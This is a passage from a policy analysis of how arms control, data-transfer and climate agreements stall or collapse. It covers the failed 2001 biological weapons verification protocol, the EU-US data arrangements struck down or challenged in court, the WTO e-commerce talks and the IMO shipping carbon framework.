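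The aims of Russia and the developing countries soon caused trouble. Russia proposed threshold quantities, so that a laboratory holding less than a set amount of a germ would count as innocent. But a few kilograms can be enough for an attack, and a factory can grow a large stock from a starter culture within days, so a weapons programme could have stayed below the threshold until it needed the weapons. Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted an expert panel with the power to overrule a country that refused an export. They also wanted to abolish the Australia Group and its shared export controls. Western governments rejected these proposals, but under the consensus rule they could not force the other countries to drop them.

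### What the inspectors would have done

Chairman Tóth's compromise text of March 2001 left out most of what Russia and developing countries had demanded. Under it, each country would declare the sites most useful to a weapons-maker. Inspectors would visit some of these at random, and could make a "clarification visit" if a declaration looked wrong or seemed to omit a site. A country that suspected another of breaking the ban could ask for a challenge investigation.

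Rosenberg defended the text in *Allergic Reaction* in the summer of 2001, when she chaired a working group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists. She repeated a former senior CIA official's argument that a commercial plant is the best cover for a secret programme because it can buy the equipment openly. If the plant might receive inspectors, the government would have to move the work to a hidden site, where a leak or an odd purchase could prompt a challenge investigation. She therefore thought the visits would help even though she did not expect them to uncover weapons. Inspectors would not need to learn everything a plant did, because they would only compare what it could make with what its owners said it made, as UN inspectors had done in Iraq.

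How much the visits would have achieved depends on how hard it is to make weapons in secret. Ward thinks one room of small equipment could produce enough for a devastating attack, and that a government could take over an ordinary factory once it had decided to use the weapons. If he is right, the visits would have taken away a weapons programme's most convenient cover but not stopped it.

### Secrets worth protecting

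In the 1990s a new drug took ten to twelve years to develop and cost about $360 million. Part of a biotechnology company's value lay in microbes it had spent years improving. Anyone with a tiny sample of these microbes can grow more, so a visitor with a swab might leave with the product. Similarly, someone who copies an AI model's trained parameters has the whole model. Companies also worried that customers would take an inspection as a sign of guilt.

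Rosenberg replied that drug companies already accepted more intrusive inspections from the American Food and Drug Administration and from countries that imported their products. This is a good reply, but those inspections let the companies sell their products. A weapons inspection would give them nothing in return, and the inspector might come from a competitor's country.

The companies could also point to a bad experience. In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological sites, mainly to settle suspicions about the former Soviet weapons programme. Russia repeatedly kept British and American visitors out of the most suspicious areas. In February 1994 Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana that the American army had built during the Second World War to produce anthrax. The State Department handled the visit poorly, which made the industry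 warier of international inspections. Pfizer had taken a commercial risk for a diplomatic exchange that would break down by 1996.

American companies wanted "managed access", which means limiting what inspectors may see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a plant's staff may cover equipment, put away papers and switch off computers during a challenge inspection. If they hide something relevant, the country must try to answer the inspectors' questions in another way.

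People disagree about whether managed access weakened the biological protocol, partly because they compare it with different alternatives. It is a concession compared with letting inspectors go wherever they like. But Rosenberg describes it as stricter than the rule the United States had put in its place in the text, which gave the host country control of access. The important question is whether a host that refuses access must offer other evidence.

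American drug companies also favoured a "green light" rule for challenge investigations, under which three-quarters of the protocol's governing council would have to vote for an investigation before it could start. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a "red light" rule, so an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. On a council of 40, 11 governments could block an inspection under the green-light rule just by not voting for it, whereas the red-light rule requires 30 votes to stop one.

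### Too intrusive and too weak

The American delegation pressed for many changes that protected company or military secrets. The changes in this table come from Rosenberg, and the objections come from American officials in 2001.

| What the United States sought | Effect on inspections | Later American objection |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions for some biodefence sites | Fewer military sites to declare | A country could hide weapons work at sites it need not declare |
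| No declaration of production plants other than vaccine plants | Fewer commercial sites to declare | The same |
| No sampling during visits | Inspectors could look but not test | Visits would find almost nothing useful |
| Host-country control of access | The host could keep inspectors away from sensitive areas | The same |
| Visits to increase "confidence in the consistency of declarations", not to confirm their accuracy | A less demanding purpose | The text would not improve verification |

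Rosenberg says the ban on sampling and the host's control of access matched what American industry wanted. The exemptions for biodefence protected the government's own work. Together these changes made inspections less likely to find anything, and American officials then gave that as a reason to reject the inspections.

In his speech of 25 July, Mahley said inspections could expose commercial secrets but had "almost no chance of discovering anything useful" at a guilty site. He also said the draft would not protect American biodefence programmes well enough and would do little to deter countries from seeking weapons, and he attacked other countries' attempts to use the talks against export controls. An official cited by Whitehair and Brugger said a policy review had found 37 problems with the draft.

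Inspections can be both too intrusive and too weak. An honest company might lose a secret during a visit, while a guilty government hides its work somewhere else. Weakening the inspections may not solve this problem. Suppose strict inspections would give a government added security worth 8 but expose secrets worth 10. If weaker inspections expose secrets worth only 5 but add security worth only 3, the government still has no reason to accept them. A government in this position would not accept any version of inspections, so its win-set on that issue is empty, and other countries gain nothing by meeting its demands.

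Mahley had been more optimistic ten months earlier. In September 2000 he told Congress that chemical inspections had shown that inspectors could protect confidential information. He said the effect on American sites "should be manageable". He also said that the United States had never expected the protocol to make the convention effectively verifiable. It wanted more openness about sites that a government could misuse, which might make cheating harder. By that standard, the lack of effective verification was a poor reason to reject the text in 2001, although he could still argue that concessions had left it with too little openness to be useful.

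### Who ended the talks?

Rosenberg blames the US government. The Western allies and the Latin American countries supported the chairman's text as the basis for finishing the negotiations that year, and most of the Western allies had wanted a stronger one. She thinks the new administration opposed arms control treaties on principle, and that officials had encouraged companies to complain so that the officials could keep their reasons private. The administration's rejection of Kyoto a few months earlier fits her account. But she was campaigning for the bioweapons protocol, and her claims about officials' motives are harder to check than her list of concessions.

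Officials from the two administrations also disagreed about whether Clinton's government would have accepted the text. Colin Powell, the new secretary of state, said it would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated policy on biological weapons in Clinton's White House, replied it would have "embraced" the protocol. Both answers look too confident given Ward's history, which describes American agencies fighting from 1995 to 2000 over whether to copy the chemical convention or seek a much smaller protocol. Rosenberg also describes a near deadlock among mid-level officials, which Clinton's White House did not resolve. A president who wanted the protocol might have overruled these officials, as George H. W. Bush had done for the chemical treaty, but Clinton had not done so in six years.

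Ward argues that the talks would have failed whatever Washington did, because the 1994 mandate had let in countries whose demands would damage the convention. His best evidence is from spring 2001. On 4 May, a group including China, Pakistan and Iran declared that "wide differences" remained and asked to return to the old bracketed draft. Iran would not accept any protocol without a solution on export controls. Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks, and Pakistan wanted countries to be able to refuse a challenge investigation on national security grounds.

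This evidence shows that the remaining bargaining would have been hard, but not that it would have failed. Ward himself recalls that China and several developing countries attacked the chairmen's texts for the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties, won concessions and let the talks finish. He thinks they were much more dissatisfied in 2001. Yet in July no other country joined the United States in rejecting the protocol. Some may have kept quiet because they expected the Americans to reject it for them. If Washington had accepted the text, those countries would have had to accept it too or block it openly.

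The way the Americans refused also raises a question about Ward's account. Their negotiators stayed silent during the April and May session, and Rosenberg suspected they hoped another country would block the text. If its collapse was certain, they could have stayed silent in July too and let Iran or Russia take the blame. They may have feared the text would pass, or that their allies would make further concessions to save it, or they may have just wanted the talks to end. Ward's argument does not rule out any of these.

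On a third view, the companies had influence, but the government was mostly responsible. Any industry will try to limit regulation, and the government decides how much weight to give its complaints. The Pentagon and the CIA also had their own secrets. Journalists revealed in September 2001 that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from equipment bought on the open market. Officials called this defensive research, but thorough declarations or visits could have exposed it.

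The best evidence for this view comes from European companies. According to Rosenberg, they cooperated with governments that favoured the protocol, although many belonged to the same multinationals as the American companies that resisted it. If she is right, the wish to protect trade secrets cannot by itself explain the American outcome. But blaming the government more than the companies is partly a judgement about duty. Even if officials should have rejected the companies' demands, those demands still helped to weaken the text.

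Of the three explanations, the US government's own choice has the most evidence as the immediate cause. The companies gave it arguments and a weaker text to attack, and the demands of Russia, Iran and others made the protocol less attractive to defend. None of this explains why the other countries stopped. Sims (2001), in *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC*, counted 40 to 50 states ready to conclude a protocol and urged them to go ahead without Washington. He conceded that Russia and China were unlikely to sign if the United States did not. Inspectors would then have visited mainly countries that few suspected, while the programmes that most worried Western governments would have stayed outside the protocol.

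### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

In 1926 the American chemical industry helped to stop the Senate from approving the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons. But by the 1980s its trade association was advising the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention on which plants to inspect and how to protect confidential data. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, companies from many countries declared their support for a ban on chemical weapons. The chairman of the later negotiations on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention copied the confidentiality rules that the chemical industry had helped to write and added further protections, such as a ban on taking samples during ordinary visits.

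The chemical industry's cooperation has four common explanations: early involvement, trial inspections, a damaged reputation and the fear of lost trade. Comparing the industry only with American drug companies cannot show which of these mattered, because the two industries differed in all four respects. Adding the European drug companies as a third case is more useful, though the account of their cooperation is Rosenberg's.

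| | American chemical companies | American drug and biotechnology companies | European drug and biotechnology companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early involvement | Helped to write the inspection rules | Mostly sought limits on inspections | Helped their governments form policies that supported the protocol |
| Trial inspections | Took part in trials before the treaty was finished | No official American trial reports in the talks, and a bad visit to Pfizer | Several European governments ran trials |
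| Damaged reputation | Yes | Much less | Much less |
| Trade penalty for staying outside | Yes | No comparable penalty | No comparable penalty |
| Response to inspections | Accepted them | Resisted them | Cooperated |

Early involvement fits all three cases if it means working on rules for a treaty the government wants. American drug companies also had plenty of contact with officials, but they used it mainly to limit inspections. Early talks can give companies time to solve problems or to weaken the draft. The companies that helped with the rules may have done so because they had already decided to accept inspections.

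Governments ran dozens of trial inspections for the chemical treaty, many in working plants, so companies could see what inspectors asked for and what they could safely hide. In the biological talks, the United States reported no trial visits. Other countries reported 12, half of them with more than one country or foreign observers taking part, and concluded in every case that visits would strengthen the convention and that hosts could protect confidential information. Rosenberg doubts that the lack of American trials explains why critics thought the text weak, since they had plenty of evidence from elsewhere. It better explains the companies' fears, because a report from a foreign laboratory would hardly reassure a manager who remembered the visit to Pfizer. A trial at a volunteer plant can test whether inspectors respect secrets, but not whether they would find a weapons programme that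 a government was determined to conceal.

The chemical industry did have a reputation to repair. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by the end of the decade the public knew that Western companies had supplied the chemical weapons programmes of Iraq and Libya. Supporting a ban let the industry distance itself from poison gas. Drug companies sold cures and had more to lose than to gain from any association with weapons. But this was as true of drug companies in Europe as in America, so an industry did not need a bad reputation to cooperate.

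The threat of lost trade explains the chemical industry's lobbying in 1997 better than it explains the industry's earlier help with the inspection rules. By 1997 the treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members were about to apply to American exporters, but the industry had begun that work years before, when nobody knew whether the treaty would ever take effect. The biological protocol had only guidelines on exports, so American drug companies would have lost little if their country stayed out. A trade penalty might have made them more willing to campaign for the protocol, but the European companies cooperated without one.

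Early involvement and trials therefore match the outcomes best, but both depend on what the government wants. Governments that supported a protocol had more reason to consult companies constructively and pay for trials, so their support may also have caused the companies' cooperation. Inspectors also have more to find with chemical weapons than with biological ones, because a militarily useful stock of nerve gas usually requires tonnes of material and a large plant. Chemical companies could expect some security in return for the inconvenience, while drug companies heard their own government say that biological inspections would achieve almost nothing.

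### Verification since 2001

The United States then opposed any talks about a protocol. On the last day of the convention's review conference in 2001, the American official John Bolton demanded an end to the negotiations, and the conference adjourned for 11 months to avoid a breakdown. Meier's *Bare-Bones Multilateralism at the BWC* describes the compromise of November 2002. States would meet once a year to discuss subjects such as national laws, disease surveillance and codes of conduct for scientists, but not verification. They left the 1994 mandate in place, so the old negotiating group still legally exists.

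Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when another review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention. Like its predecessor, the group works by consensus. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its chairman put forward in October, proposed more talks rather than an inspection system. A second group would spend a suggested 20 days a year developing measures that might include compulsory declarations, visits and investigations. These measures could be legally binding, but the draft did not require that. Investigators would have to protect "confidential proprietary rights", and governments could volunteer to run trials with industry. These last two provisions took up two of the lessons that supporters draw from the chemical treaty.

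American policy has been unclear. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) treats the pledge as a political opening. But in August 2026 the American delegation questioned the words "legally-binding" in the section on verification, according to *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). Trump's plan may not need a binding treaty, but without one a government could refuse to supply the data that an AI system would check.

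On 21 August, delegates accepted a Dutch compromise on what the new group may discuss, including banned activities, quantities of germs and toxins, and equipment, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. By the end of the session they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the report, up from about half in December 2025. But any delegation could still reject the whole text over the remaining passages.

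Some of those passages concerned an old dispute over exports of biological equipment. Importing countries still wanted to challenge export refusals, and exporting countries still wanted the final say, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) notes. Iran and Russia had raised objections in several recent sessions. The conflicts Ward described have outlasted the administration that ended the talks in 2001. This gives his account some support, but it does not prove that those conflicts would have prevented a deal then.

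Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process "risks imploding" if the group failed to agree. The group's final scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026 with a message from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who pointed out that the convention still has no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). If states adopt the plan in the October 2025 draft, the new group will report to a review conference due in 2032, unless states call a special conference sooner.

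## When parliaments, courts and technology companies undo data agreements

A weapons inspection may expose the secrets of a few hundred companies, but an agreement on sending personal data abroad affects nearly everyone with a bank account or a phone, and European privacy law lets any of them challenge it. One Austrian campaigner has twice persuaded a court to end an arrangement that thousands of companies relied on. Parliaments and governments have also stopped data agreements, sometimes against the wishes of their own industries.

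### The European Parliament and the bank data

SWIFT, a Belgian company, carries payment messages between banks around the world. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury ordered it to hand over messages from its American server and searched them for terrorist funding. At the end of 2009, SWIFT stopped keeping its European messages on that server. The Treasury then needed an agreement with the European Union to keep reading them, as Mondo Visione (2010), a financial news service, explained.

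European governments approved a nine-month interim agreement on 30 November 2009. The next day, the EU's Lisbon Treaty gave the European Parliament a veto over such agreements, as one of the Parliament's political groups pointed out (Greens/EFA, 2010). The interim agreement took effect provisionally on 1 February 2010, before the Parliament voted on it. Governments may have hoped that members would not interrupt a counter-terrorism programme that was already running.

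On 11 February 2010 the European Parliament rejected the SWIFT agreement with the United States by 378 votes to 196, with 31 abstentions. Both sides had signed the text, but the Parliament's refusal to consent left it without legal effect, according to its official record, *EU/USA agreement* (2010). Members thought the agreement transferred too much data, protected privacy too little and gave Europe nothing comparable in return. The result was less certain than the margin suggests, because a proposal by centre-right and conservative groups to postpone the vote had just failed by 290 to 305, according to Statewatch's *European Parliament votes down SWIFT agreement with the USA*. If eight members had switched sides on postponement, the agreement would have stayed in effect for the time being.

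On 8 July the Parliament approved a new agreement by 484 votes to 109, with 12 abstentions. The new text excluded transfers between EU countries (International Law Observer's *European Parliament approves SWIFT Agreement*, 2010). Europol, the EU's police agency, would check each American request, and a European monitor would watch the searches in the United States. The EU would also start work on its own search system so it could stop sending data in bulk (Finextra's *MEPs nod through Swift data sharing deal*).

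Some of these safeguards proved weak. In 2011 Europol's data protection supervisors found that Europol had approved American requests that were too vague to check properly. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gave up on the European search system in 2013. When Parliament adopted the agreement in 2010, the digital rights group EDRi complained that members had abandoned their February position (*SWIFT agreement adopted by the European Parliament*, 2010).

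The Parliament's conduct partly fits the test for hold-up, because it named its terms and consented once it had most of them. But it had made the same main demands in September 2009, before it had a veto, so it did not invent them to exploit its new position. It also had much less power over the agreement once it had consented. In October 2013 members voted 280 to 254 in favour of suspending the agreement, after documents leaked by former US National Security Agency contractor Edward Snowden suggested that the agency had tapped SWIFT's network. The Parliament could not suspend the agreement alone, and the Commission refused to propose a suspension.

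### Two annulments

Since 1995 EU law has generally barred companies from sending personal data to countries that protect it less well. The Commission can lift this restriction for a country by issuing an "adequacy decision", a formal finding that the country's protection is good enough. It has done this three times for the United States, each time relying on promises the two sides had negotiated. American companies sign up to privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, punishes those that break them.

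Each of these arrangements is legally an EU decision, not a treaty, and the EU's Court of Justice can annul it. Both were already in effect when the court annulled them, so strictly speaking neither was a late collapse, but negotiators still had to start again.

The first arrangement, Safe Harbor, dated from 2000. In 2013 Max Schrems, then a law student, complained to the Irish data regulator that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States, where Snowden's documents had shown that intelligence agencies could read it. The regulator replied that the Commission had already found Safe Harbor adequate. In October 2015 the Court of Justice ruled that regulators must investigate such complaints anyway, although only the Court can annul a Commission decision.

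The Court then annulled Safe Harbor. It held that a foreign country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. It also held that a law violates the core of the right to privacy if it gives authorities general access to the content of people's messages, and the core of the right to a fair hearing if it leaves people no legal remedy. Safe Harbor let American security needs override its privacy principles, and the Commission had not established that American law limited this.

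The second arrangement, Privacy Shield, began in 2016. American officials gave written assurances about surveillance and appointed an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle European complaints. In July 2020 the Court annulled it too. It found that American surveillance programmes collected more data than strictly necessary and that Europeans could not enforce the limits in an American court. The ombudsperson, who reported to the secretary of state and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders, was no substitute for a court.

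| Arrangement | Years in effect | Remedy for Europeans against US surveillance | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 2000–2015 | None | Annulled |
| Privacy Shield | 2016–2020 | An ombudsperson in the State Department | Annulled |
| Data Privacy Framework | Since July 2023 | A review court in the Justice Department | Upheld in 2025, appeal pending |

American negotiators offered more each time, though the Court's standard barely changed. A law limiting surveillance of foreigners and letting them sue would have helped most, but the negotiators could not offer one because only Congress could pass it. For the Data Privacy Framework, President Biden instead signed an executive order in October 2022. It limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and provides for a Data Protection Review Court whose rulings bind the intelligence agencies. A later president can change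 the order at any time.

### The third arrangement on appeal

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who sits on the board of France's data protection authority, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He sued as a private citizen (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). He argued that the American review court was not independent and that the agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval.

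The General Court rejected both arguments on 3 September 2025. The American attorney general can dismiss the review court's judges only for good cause, and the intelligence agencies may not interfere with their work. The General Court also held that judges need not approve bulk collection in advance if they can review it afterwards. It assessed the framework as it stood in July 2023, so President Trump's actions since January 2025 could not affect the result. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, described the framework after the ruling as "politically fragile" and still untested in the higher court.

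Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025 (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). He was still waiting for a judgment in November 2026 (Duball, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, 2026). A defeat for him might not settle the matter, because the General Court did not decide whether he was entitled to sue, and the Court of Justice could dismiss his case on that point alone.

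American oversight has meanwhile weakened. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency, checks whether the intelligence agencies follow Biden's order. Trump fired its three Democratic members in January 2025, which left the board without a quorum. One of them, Travis LeBlanc, said in an interview published in Just Security that the EU had relied substantially on the board's independent reports.

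LeBlanc and his colleague Edward Felten sued, and in May 2025 a federal judge ruled their dismissals illegal (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). An appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2025), suspended the ruling that summer. In October it put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute over a fired FTC commissioner (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025).

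On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may fire members of independent agencies without limit, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. The ruling makes it harder for LeBlanc and Felten to win their case, which was apparently still open in mid-November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the appeals court to side with them. The board still publishes staff reports, but Beth Williams is the only member who appears in its 2026 news (PCLOB's *Events and Press*).

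The Supreme Court's ruling also gave Schrems a new argument. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to oversee data protection, and his organisation, noyb, counted 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision on the framework. In noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, he called on the Commission to withdraw the decision. The joint board of the EU's data protection authorities asked the Commission in July to review the framework. By August, Schrems's lawyers were drafting another challenge.

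Officials on both sides say the framework is safe. Alex Greenstein, who runs it for the US Department of Commerce, told a conference in November that FTC commissioners can still enforce companies' promises. That addresses the FTC's powers, but the Charter also requires the agency to be independent. The Commission's Louisa Klingvall said, according to Duball, that the ruling mainly concerns the framework's commercial side and hardly touches government access to data. She is right about the ruling, but both earlier arrangements were struck down over government access, and checking that access is the oversight board's job.

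More than 3,700 organisations now take part in the framework. If the Court annuls it, most transfers will probably continue for a while, as they did in 2015 and 2020, because companies can use standard contracts that promise European levels of protection. But a contract between two companies cannot bind an intelligence agency, and in 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for relying on such contracts.

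### Washington drops its own proposals

The American government gave up data rules at the World Trade Organization that its technology companies wanted. About 90 of the organisation's members had been negotiating an agreement on electronic commerce since 2019, and the United States had proposed three of the most ambitious clauses. These would stop governments from blocking transfers of data across borders for business, making companies store data locally (data localisation), or demanding a program's source code as a condition of selling it in their country.

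In October 2023 the United States told the other delegations that it no longer supported these proposals. The office of the US trade representative, Katherine Tai, said that many countries, including the United States, were reconsidering how to regulate data and source code, and that governments should not settle the question in trade rules before finishing that work. Senator Elizabeth Warren and several consumer groups had argued that the clauses would help large technology companies escape regulation.

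The clause on source code worried people who wanted to regulate AI, because a regulator may need to see how a system works before allowing it on the market. The American proposals were closely based on a 2020 trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, whose source-code clause also covers algorithms. That agreement lets regulators demand code for a specific investigation or inspection. The dispute was therefore mostly about whether they could also demand it for routine checks on every product in a category.

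Trade associations for technology companies and the US Chamber of Commerce protested that the reversal would encourage other governments to shut out American services and would leave China to shape the rules. Ron Wyden, the Democratic chair of the Senate committee responsible for trade, made a similar complaint about his own party's administration. He also thought Tai's office had not consulted Congress adequately. Congress had approved the agreement with Mexico and Canada by large majorities less than four years earlier, so the administration had little reason to think that legislators would reject the same clauses.

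This was a voluntary defection, and a change of mind within the administration about regulating large technology companies explains it better than either of the usual causes, hold-up or a change of government. The administration asked for nothing in exchange, which counts against hold-up. It had also supported the proposals for more than two years before dropping them, so a change of government cannot explain the timing.

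The reversal may have mattered less than the companies claimed. The three clauses were among the most disputed parts of the draft. China, which took part in the talks, requires companies to store some kinds of data inside the country, and the EU wanted a broad exception for privacy. Negotiators might have dropped or weakened the clauses even with American support, but the clauses lost their main sponsor when the United States withdrew that support in October 2023.

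Australia, Japan and Singapore, which led the talks, published a finished text in July 2024 without the three subjects that the United States no longer wanted. It covers simpler matters such as electronic signatures, online consumer protection and a ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions. The United States still did not support it, saying that the text fell short, especially in its exception for national security. Brazil, Indonesia and Turkey also withheld their support.

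Under the WTO's consensus rule, the remaining supporters need the consent of all 166 members, including those that never joined the talks, to add the agreement to the WTO's body of law. They asked for it in early 2025, and India was among the members that objected. Supporters can apply the text among themselves without India's consent, but the WTO's dispute settlement procedure would not then cover it. The United States has since sought promises on data from individual countries. In July 2025, for instance, Indonesia agreed to give companies certainty that they could transfer personal data to the United States.

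### A privacy bill that lost both sides

Tai's office had wanted to leave Congress room to write its own rules. Congress came close to doing so in 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act, which would have been the first general federal privacy law. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House commerce committee, and Maria Cantwell, her Democratic counterpart in the Senate, published a draft in April. It limited companies to the data they needed, overrode most state privacy laws and let individuals sue. Each party had made a concession, since Republicans had long opposed such lawsuits and many Democrats wanted to keep the state laws.

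Business groups wanted one national law to replace the growing number of state laws, but they objected to this version. The US Chamber of Commerce thought it left too many state rules in place and would lead to a large number of lawsuits. Advertisers feared that its limits on data would ruin targeted advertising.

State officials objected to losing their laws. California's privacy agency said the bill would weaken protections Californians already had. A group of state attorneys general, led by California's, asked Congress to set minimum protections that states could exceed. Congress could not satisfy both the state officials and the Chamber, because the stronger override of state laws that companies wanted would reduce the states' power.

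Civil-rights groups had supported much of the original draft, which banned companies from using personal data to discriminate and made large companies assess the harm their algorithms might do. A revised version in June removed those parts, apparently to win over Republicans. Dozens of civil-rights and consumer groups then asked the committee to postpone its work, and some withdrew their support. Republican leaders in the House still opposed the bill, partly because of the lawsuits. McMorris Rodgers cancelled her committee's voting session on 27 June, shortly before it was to begin. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

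The committee had approved a similar bill in 2022 by 53 votes to 2. Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic speaker of the House and a Californian, did not bring it to a full House vote because she shared California's concern about the bill's effect on the state's own law. In 2024 Republican leaders blocked the new bill. Much the same compromise had failed under both parties, which suggests that the disagreements over lawsuits and state laws mattered more than which party led the House.

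The act would not have saved the transatlantic arrangements, because it would have regulated companies, and the Court of Justice had objected mainly to surveillance by American intelligence agencies. But its failure left American negotiators without a national privacy law to point to when they asked other governments for rules on data.

### Courts that rule late and companies that disagree

People who object to a data agreement can still bring it down after it has taken effect, unlike most opponents of an arms control treaty. Under European privacy law, anyone whose data crosses a border can complain to a regulator at any time, and the case may reach the Court of Justice years later. The Court annulled Safe Harbor, for example, after fifteen years.

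Negotiators can reduce this risk by writing a formal international agreement, because EU institutions and governments may ask the Court for an opinion before the EU concludes one. The European Parliament requested an opinion in 2014 on an agreement to share airline passengers' data with Canada, and in 2017 the Court found that the EU could not conclude it as drafted. The opinion took more than two years, but it came before the agreement had taken effect. This procedure does not cover adequacy decisions, so nobody could use it for the three American arrangements.

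An AI safety agreement could come before the same court if it sent Europeans' personal data to inspectors abroad. Chatbot conversation records would contain a lot of such data, while a count of the chips in a data centre would contain almost none.

Companies also take less predictable positions on data than the chemical industry took on poison gas. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted WTO rules to protect the movement of data and opposed a privacy law that would have restricted the use of data at home. Large American cloud companies depend on transatlantic transfers, but their European competitors might gain customers if the Court annulled the Data Privacy Framework. A government that counts on industry to defend a data agreement therefore needs to know which companies would benefit from each clause, and whether a late change would turn any of them against the agreement.

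## When outside pressure turns states that had agreed

The shipping deal stalled even though the main association of shipowners wanted a worldwide price on ships' carbon emissions and the UN agency that would set the price can decide by a two-thirds vote. The plastics talks, which also stalled, have no such voting rule. In 2025 the United States threatened to punish countries that carried on with the shipping deal, whereas it had left other countries free to carry on with Kyoto after rejecting it in 2001.

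### A carbon price for ships

Ships burn about 350 million tonnes of fuel oil a year and produce about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency with 176 members, regulates them. In 2023 its members agreed unanimously to reach net-zero emissions from shipping by or around 2050. They then negotiated the Net-Zero Framework to turn that goal into law, as a new chapter in Annex VI of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships.

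The framework would limit how much greenhouse gas a large ship releases per unit of energy, counting emissions from making its fuel as well as from burning it. Each ship would face two targets, which Gabbatiss (2025) sets out in *Q&A*. The easier one requires a cut of 4 per cent in 2028, relative to ordinary shipping fuel, rising to 30 per cent in 2035. The stricter one rises from 17 to 43 per cent over the same years.

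The owner of a ship that missed a target would have to buy "remedial units", at $100 a tonne for emissions between the two targets and $380 a tonne for emissions above the easier one. For emissions above the easier target, the owner could instead buy "surplus units" from the owners of ships that had done better than required. Suppose a ship on ordinary fuel emits 100 tonnes in 2028. Its owner would pay $380 on 4 of those tonnes and $100 on another 13, which comes to $2,820, or about $28 for each tonne emitted. At the same prices, the bill for the same emissions in 2035 would be $12,700.

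The payments for remedial units would go into a fund, which researchers at University College London expected to raise $11–12 billion a year at first. The fund would reward ships that use nearly emission-free fuels and help poorer countries with the costs of the change. But negotiators left the rules for sharing out the money to later guidelines, according to the *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry.

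The framework was already a compromise. More than 60 countries had favoured a levy on every tonne of emissions, but China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and others preferred tradable credits. Negotiators dropped the levy and built the text on a proposal from Singapore. On 11 April 2025 Saudi Arabia called for a vote in the IMO's environment committee, which approved the text by 63 to 16. About 24 countries abstained, including Pacific island states that thought the text too weak. Approval needed only a simple majority, and UCL (2025) expected formal adoption in October to succeed.

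### The American campaign

The American delegation had walked out two days before the April vote, warning of "reciprocal measures" if the plan went ahead. Four government departments repeated the threat in August. On 10 October, four days before the adoption session, the administration listed measures it might take against countries that voted yes. Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*, a law firm's summary, mentions limits on access to American ports, visa restrictions, port fees, penalties and sanctions. The administration also threatened tariffs, according to E&E News. On 16 October, during the session, President Trump wrote that the United States would not adhere to the tax "in any way, shape, or form" (Mcarthur, 2025, *Trump Says US Won't Adhere to Global Carbon Tax*).

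American officials also applied pressure in private. According to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*, Finnish delegate Anita Mäkinen said the officials focused on small island states and countries that register many ships. Delegates from one Pacific state said senior American officials had pressed several Pacific governments to withdraw their support.

Threats like these can shrink a state's win-set while the text stays the same. Suppose a small country would gain 5 from the framework but lose 8 from American port fees and visa limits if it supported it. The country now prefers no framework, though it would accept the same text without the threat. Washington could hardly have punished all 63 supporters, since they included the European Union's members, China and Japan. But each small country had to worry about being singled out, and a roll-call vote would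 show Washington how it had voted.

MARPOL allows a country to decline an amendment, so the United States could have opted out. But foreign ships carry most American trade, and opting out would not have exempted them from the charge. Washington had to stop the framework for everyone to keep the charge out of its import costs.

### The vote to adjourn

The session opened in London on 14 October 2025, and American and Saudi delegates spent much of the week on procedure, starting with a challenge to the agenda. On the last day Brazil asked for a vote on adoption. Singapore had suggested a delay, according to the shipping news site gCaptain, and Saudi Arabia then called for a vote on adjourning for a year. Riviera reported that the Saudi delegate asked the committee to "take a pause and choose unity". The IMO's lawyers advised that a procedural motion comes before a vote on substance, so the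 committee voted on adjournment first.

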